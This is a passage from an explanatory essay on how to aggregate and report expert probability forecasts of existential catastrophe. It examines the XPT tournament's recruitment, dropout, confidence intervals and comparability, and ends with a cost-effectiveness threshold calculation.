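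The case for the mean is strongest when one forecaster is right and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) formally derive the same condition, that averaging is correct when exactly one of several cases applies and the weights are the probabilities of those cases.

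The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who started from the same belief and then read roughly the same evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that log odds measure the strength of evidence, so averaging them gives the belief of an imaginary forecaster who received evidence of average strength.

All of these summaries can be wrong if forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start at 1%, and each finds a separate clue that raises her estimate to 5%. Each clue multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so someone with both clues should estimate 21.5%, but the median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds are all 5%. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) show more generally that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best use of the forecasters' information. They recommend extremizing the average, which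 means pushing it further from the average rate at which such events happen.

In the two-clue example, that means pushing 5% up, away from 1%. But some researchers define extremizing as a push away from 50%, which would move 5% down. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) uses that definition and proves that a small push is more likely to help than to harm a summary close to the average of log odds. The proof covers a range of problems, so the push can still be wrong in a particular case. Nobody knows the average rate of extinction, so nobody knows which way to push. Multiplying the forecasters' odds together has a similar fault. Tammet and colleagues show that multiplying counts the shared starting belief twice unless the analyst divides that belief out once. Without that correction, the example gives 0.28%, which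 is lower than either forecaster's answer.

In tests on questions with known answers, the geometric mean of odds was slightly more accurate than the median or the mean. On 856 resolved Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, its Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. On 330 more recent questions, the scores were 0.090, 0.091 and 0.094, in the same order. The Forecasting Research Institute found that median forecasts on the XPT's resolved questions were more accurate than those of typical individuals.

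None of this shows which summary is best for extinction. If one method gives 1% and another 0.55%, and 1% is correct, it would take about 2,000 unrelated questions like this for the results to favour the correct method by 20 to 1.

A single careless or extreme answer usually has little effect on the median, but a small change in who takes part can move it a lot when the group is split into two camps. If 51 people say 0.1% and 49 say 20%, the median is 0.1%. If two of the sceptics are replaced by people who say 20%, the median jumps to 20%, while the mean rises only from 9.9% to 10.2%. The researcher should choose the headline summary before seeing the answers, and publish the other summaries beside it.

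### Who answered and who stayed

To find experts for the XPT, the institute contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. More than 500 people expressed interest. The 80 experts it chose included 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biology, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has done much to promote work on existential risk. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk.

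A difference like this can make two groups' answers differ even if expertise has no effect. Suppose that everyone who had attended a meetup answered 10% and everyone else answered 2%. The experts' mean would be 5.4% and the superforecasters' 2.7%. Even if the real answers followed this pattern, that would not show that the experts were wrong, because some people may go to the meetups because they studied the risks and became worried. Separate medians for people who had and hadn't attended would show how much of the gap between experts and superforecasters is associated with attendance.

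Many experts also left before the end. A reader of the institute's announcement gave dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. These rates match the counts of people who started and finished, which fell from 89 to 72 for superforecasters and from 80 to 39 for experts. The starting numbers are from Williams. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of two versions of the XPT paper, quotes the finishing numbers from a footnote in the journal article.

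The same reader suspected that the experts who agreed to take part were unusually open to strange ideas, including that humanity might soon die out. Some participants gave more ordinary reasons for losing interest. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and thought feedback from others had often taken more than a week. If people left because they were busy, their views may have been similar to those of the people who stayed.

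A researcher who has answers only from the people who finished can work out how much dropout could matter in the worst case. For the superforecasters, the median of the full group must lie between the 39th and 63rd percentiles of the finishers' answers, even if everyone who left had extreme views. For the experts, the finishers' median puts no limit on the full group's median, because more than half of the group is missing.

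Karger and colleagues were in a better position than this because they had earlier forecasts from people who left, and they used them in some analyses. Comparing those people's first forecasts with the first forecasts of people who stayed would show whether the groups already differed. Reviewers for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, asked whether the researchers had adequately considered bias from dropout. According to *Deep Analysis*, the journal version added no formal test for it.

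### Narrow intervals and wide disagreement

The XPT paper gives a 95% confidence interval for each median. To calculate one, a computer draws a new group at random from the actual answers, with repeats allowed, and records its median. It does this many times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these medians. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the top of the interval was only about twice the bottom for superforecasters, and five times for general experts on existential risk.

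These intervals estimate how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people, not how much the forecasters disagree. Suppose that of 100 forecasters, 35 say 0.001%, 30 say 1% and 35 say 30%. Nearly every new group drawn from them will also have a median of 1%, so the 95% interval runs from 1% to 1%. Yet 70 of the forecasters gave answers that differ from the median by a factor of at least 30. Rounding can also make the interval this narrow, because many people then give exactly the same figure.

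Forecasters in the XPT disagreed widely about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest estimate above zero. Most of the 29 AI experts answered between 0.1% and near certainty, but two gave far lower figures. The 15 general experts on existential risk agreed most closely, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

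For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' answers differed by a factor of about ten billion. Two people who agree that a risk is negligible may write down different numbers, such as 0.001% and 0.0000001%. Quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, are therefore more useful than the full range. Plotting probabilities this small on a scale where each step is a factor of ten also helps.

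The intervals may also be too narrow for their own purpose, because the calculation usually treats answers as independent, but XPT participants worked in teams and read one another's forecasts. If teams have 12 members and the correlation between teammates' answers is 0.1, the interval for a mean should be about 45% wider than the usual calculation gives. The effect on a median should be similar.

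An interval around a median also doesn't show how sure each forecaster is. Two people may both say 1%, even though one has studied the question for years and expects no argument to move her far, while the other expects to end up anywhere between 0.01% and 10% after a month of reading. Researchers can ask each forecaster, "What are the lowest and highest answers you can imagine giving after another month of study?"

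### Auditing the experts' 6%

Readers need ten pieces of information to interpret a published probability of catastrophe. The table gives them for the XPT experts' estimate of a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, which appeared in a journal in 2025.

| What to report | The XPT experts' 6% |
|---|---|
| Exact text of the question | In the long 2023 report, but not in the announcement |
| Event threshold | World population below 5,000, from any cause |
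| Horizon | By 2100, with forecasts made between June and October 2022 |
| Condition | None, so answers allow for the precautions each expert expected |
| Response format | Percentage |
| Anchors shown | Earlier published forecasts, then other participants' forecasts |
| Sample | 80 experts chosen from over 500 people who expressed interest; about half left early |
| Reward | Prizes for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts |
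| Full distribution | Individual answers are public, but the headline gives only a median |
| Result under another wording or format | Not tested on the experts |

The 2025 article reports forecasts that people made before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which is easy to miss when citing it for what experts think now. The sample also needs careful interpretation. Nobody specialises in every possible cause of extinction, so a "domain expert" on the total risk is someone who knows part of the subject well. The Unjournal's reviewers also asked about anchoring, meaning whether seeing earlier forecasts had pulled participants' answers towards those figures.

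The most serious gap is that the experts answered in only one format. The public's median fell roughly a millionfold when the institute asked for odds instead and gave examples of rare events, and nobody knows how far the experts' median would fall.

A fair summary of the figure is: "In 2022, the median answer among experts unusually involved with existential risk was a 6% chance that the world's population would fall below 5,000 by 2100. They answered in percentages after seeing other people's forecasts." This is longer than "experts say 6%", but it lets readers judge which other figures are comparable.

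The experts' 6% can be compared with the superforecasters' 1%, because both groups answered the same question in the same format at the same time. The gap between them still reflects differences in recruitment and dropout as well as expertise. The 6% can also be compared with the same experts' 20% for the death of a tenth of humanity. The public's 5% is less comparable, because the public answered a similar question in percentages but didn't spend months discussing it.

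The experts' 6% should not be compared with the AI researchers' median of 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, because the AI Impacts question covered only AI, included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and in its general wording had no deadline. The 20% from the concerned group in the institute's adversarial collaboration is also for a different event, and the institute chose those people partly because they were worried. Hadshar lists the superforecasters' medians beside estimates from Ord, Carlsmith and Metaculus, which is useful for seeing what people have published, but the estimates are answers to different questions.

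Even two studies with the same organiser can define the same word differently. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100. In a later study that the institute ran with the Open Nuclear Network, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risk, another group of superforecasters gave 1% by 2045. The XPT counted only disasters that killed a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the later study counted any that killed more than 10 million. The later study had a much lower threshold but a much earlier deadline, so we can't tell from the two figures whether opinion changed.

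### Using the number, a range or the ranking

Some of these problems affect rankings less than they affect single probabilities. The institute found that XPT participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the general level of danger, and that part cancels out when each forecaster compares two risks. The ratio between the public's answers about AI and about extinction from any cause also stayed roughly the same when the format changed.

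But a ranking depends on the event and the deadline. The superforecasters' medians implied that nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but only about a fifth as likely by 2100. Rankings can also differ between forecasters. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction by 2100. Ord, who was estimating existential catastrophe over a century, put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, making the pandemics over thirty times as likely.

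A ranking also can't tell a government how much to spend. For that, it can work out how high the risk would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. If a precaution costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a loss L, it pays for itself when the probability of the loss is above

p = C / (f × L)

Suppose the government values each life at $10 million and counts only the eight billion people now alive, so that L is $80 quadrillion. A $10 billion programme that removes a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI is worth buying if that risk is above about 1 in 800,000. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3% and its superforecasters gave 0.38%, so the programme is worth buying on either estimate. Among the medians for extinction from AI by 2100 in the XPT and its public surveys, only the 1 in 30 million that the public gave in the odds format falls below the threshold.

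If the precaution costs $100 trillion, a little less than a year of the world's output, the break-even risk is 1.25%. The precaution is then worth taking if we use the experts' median, but not if we use the superforecasters'. The choice of summary can matter as much as the choice of group. For the five invented answers at the start of this section, the mean of 11.2% is above the break-even risk, but the median of 1% and the geometric mean of odds, 0.55%, are below it.

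A government that thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected losses rise in proportion to the probability. It should also check whether the mean depends on one or two people. Without the forecaster who said 50%, the invented group's mean falls to 1.5%, just above the break-even risk. At that mean, the precaution would not be worth buying if it removed a twentieth of the risk instead of a tenth, because the break-even risk would double to 2.5%.
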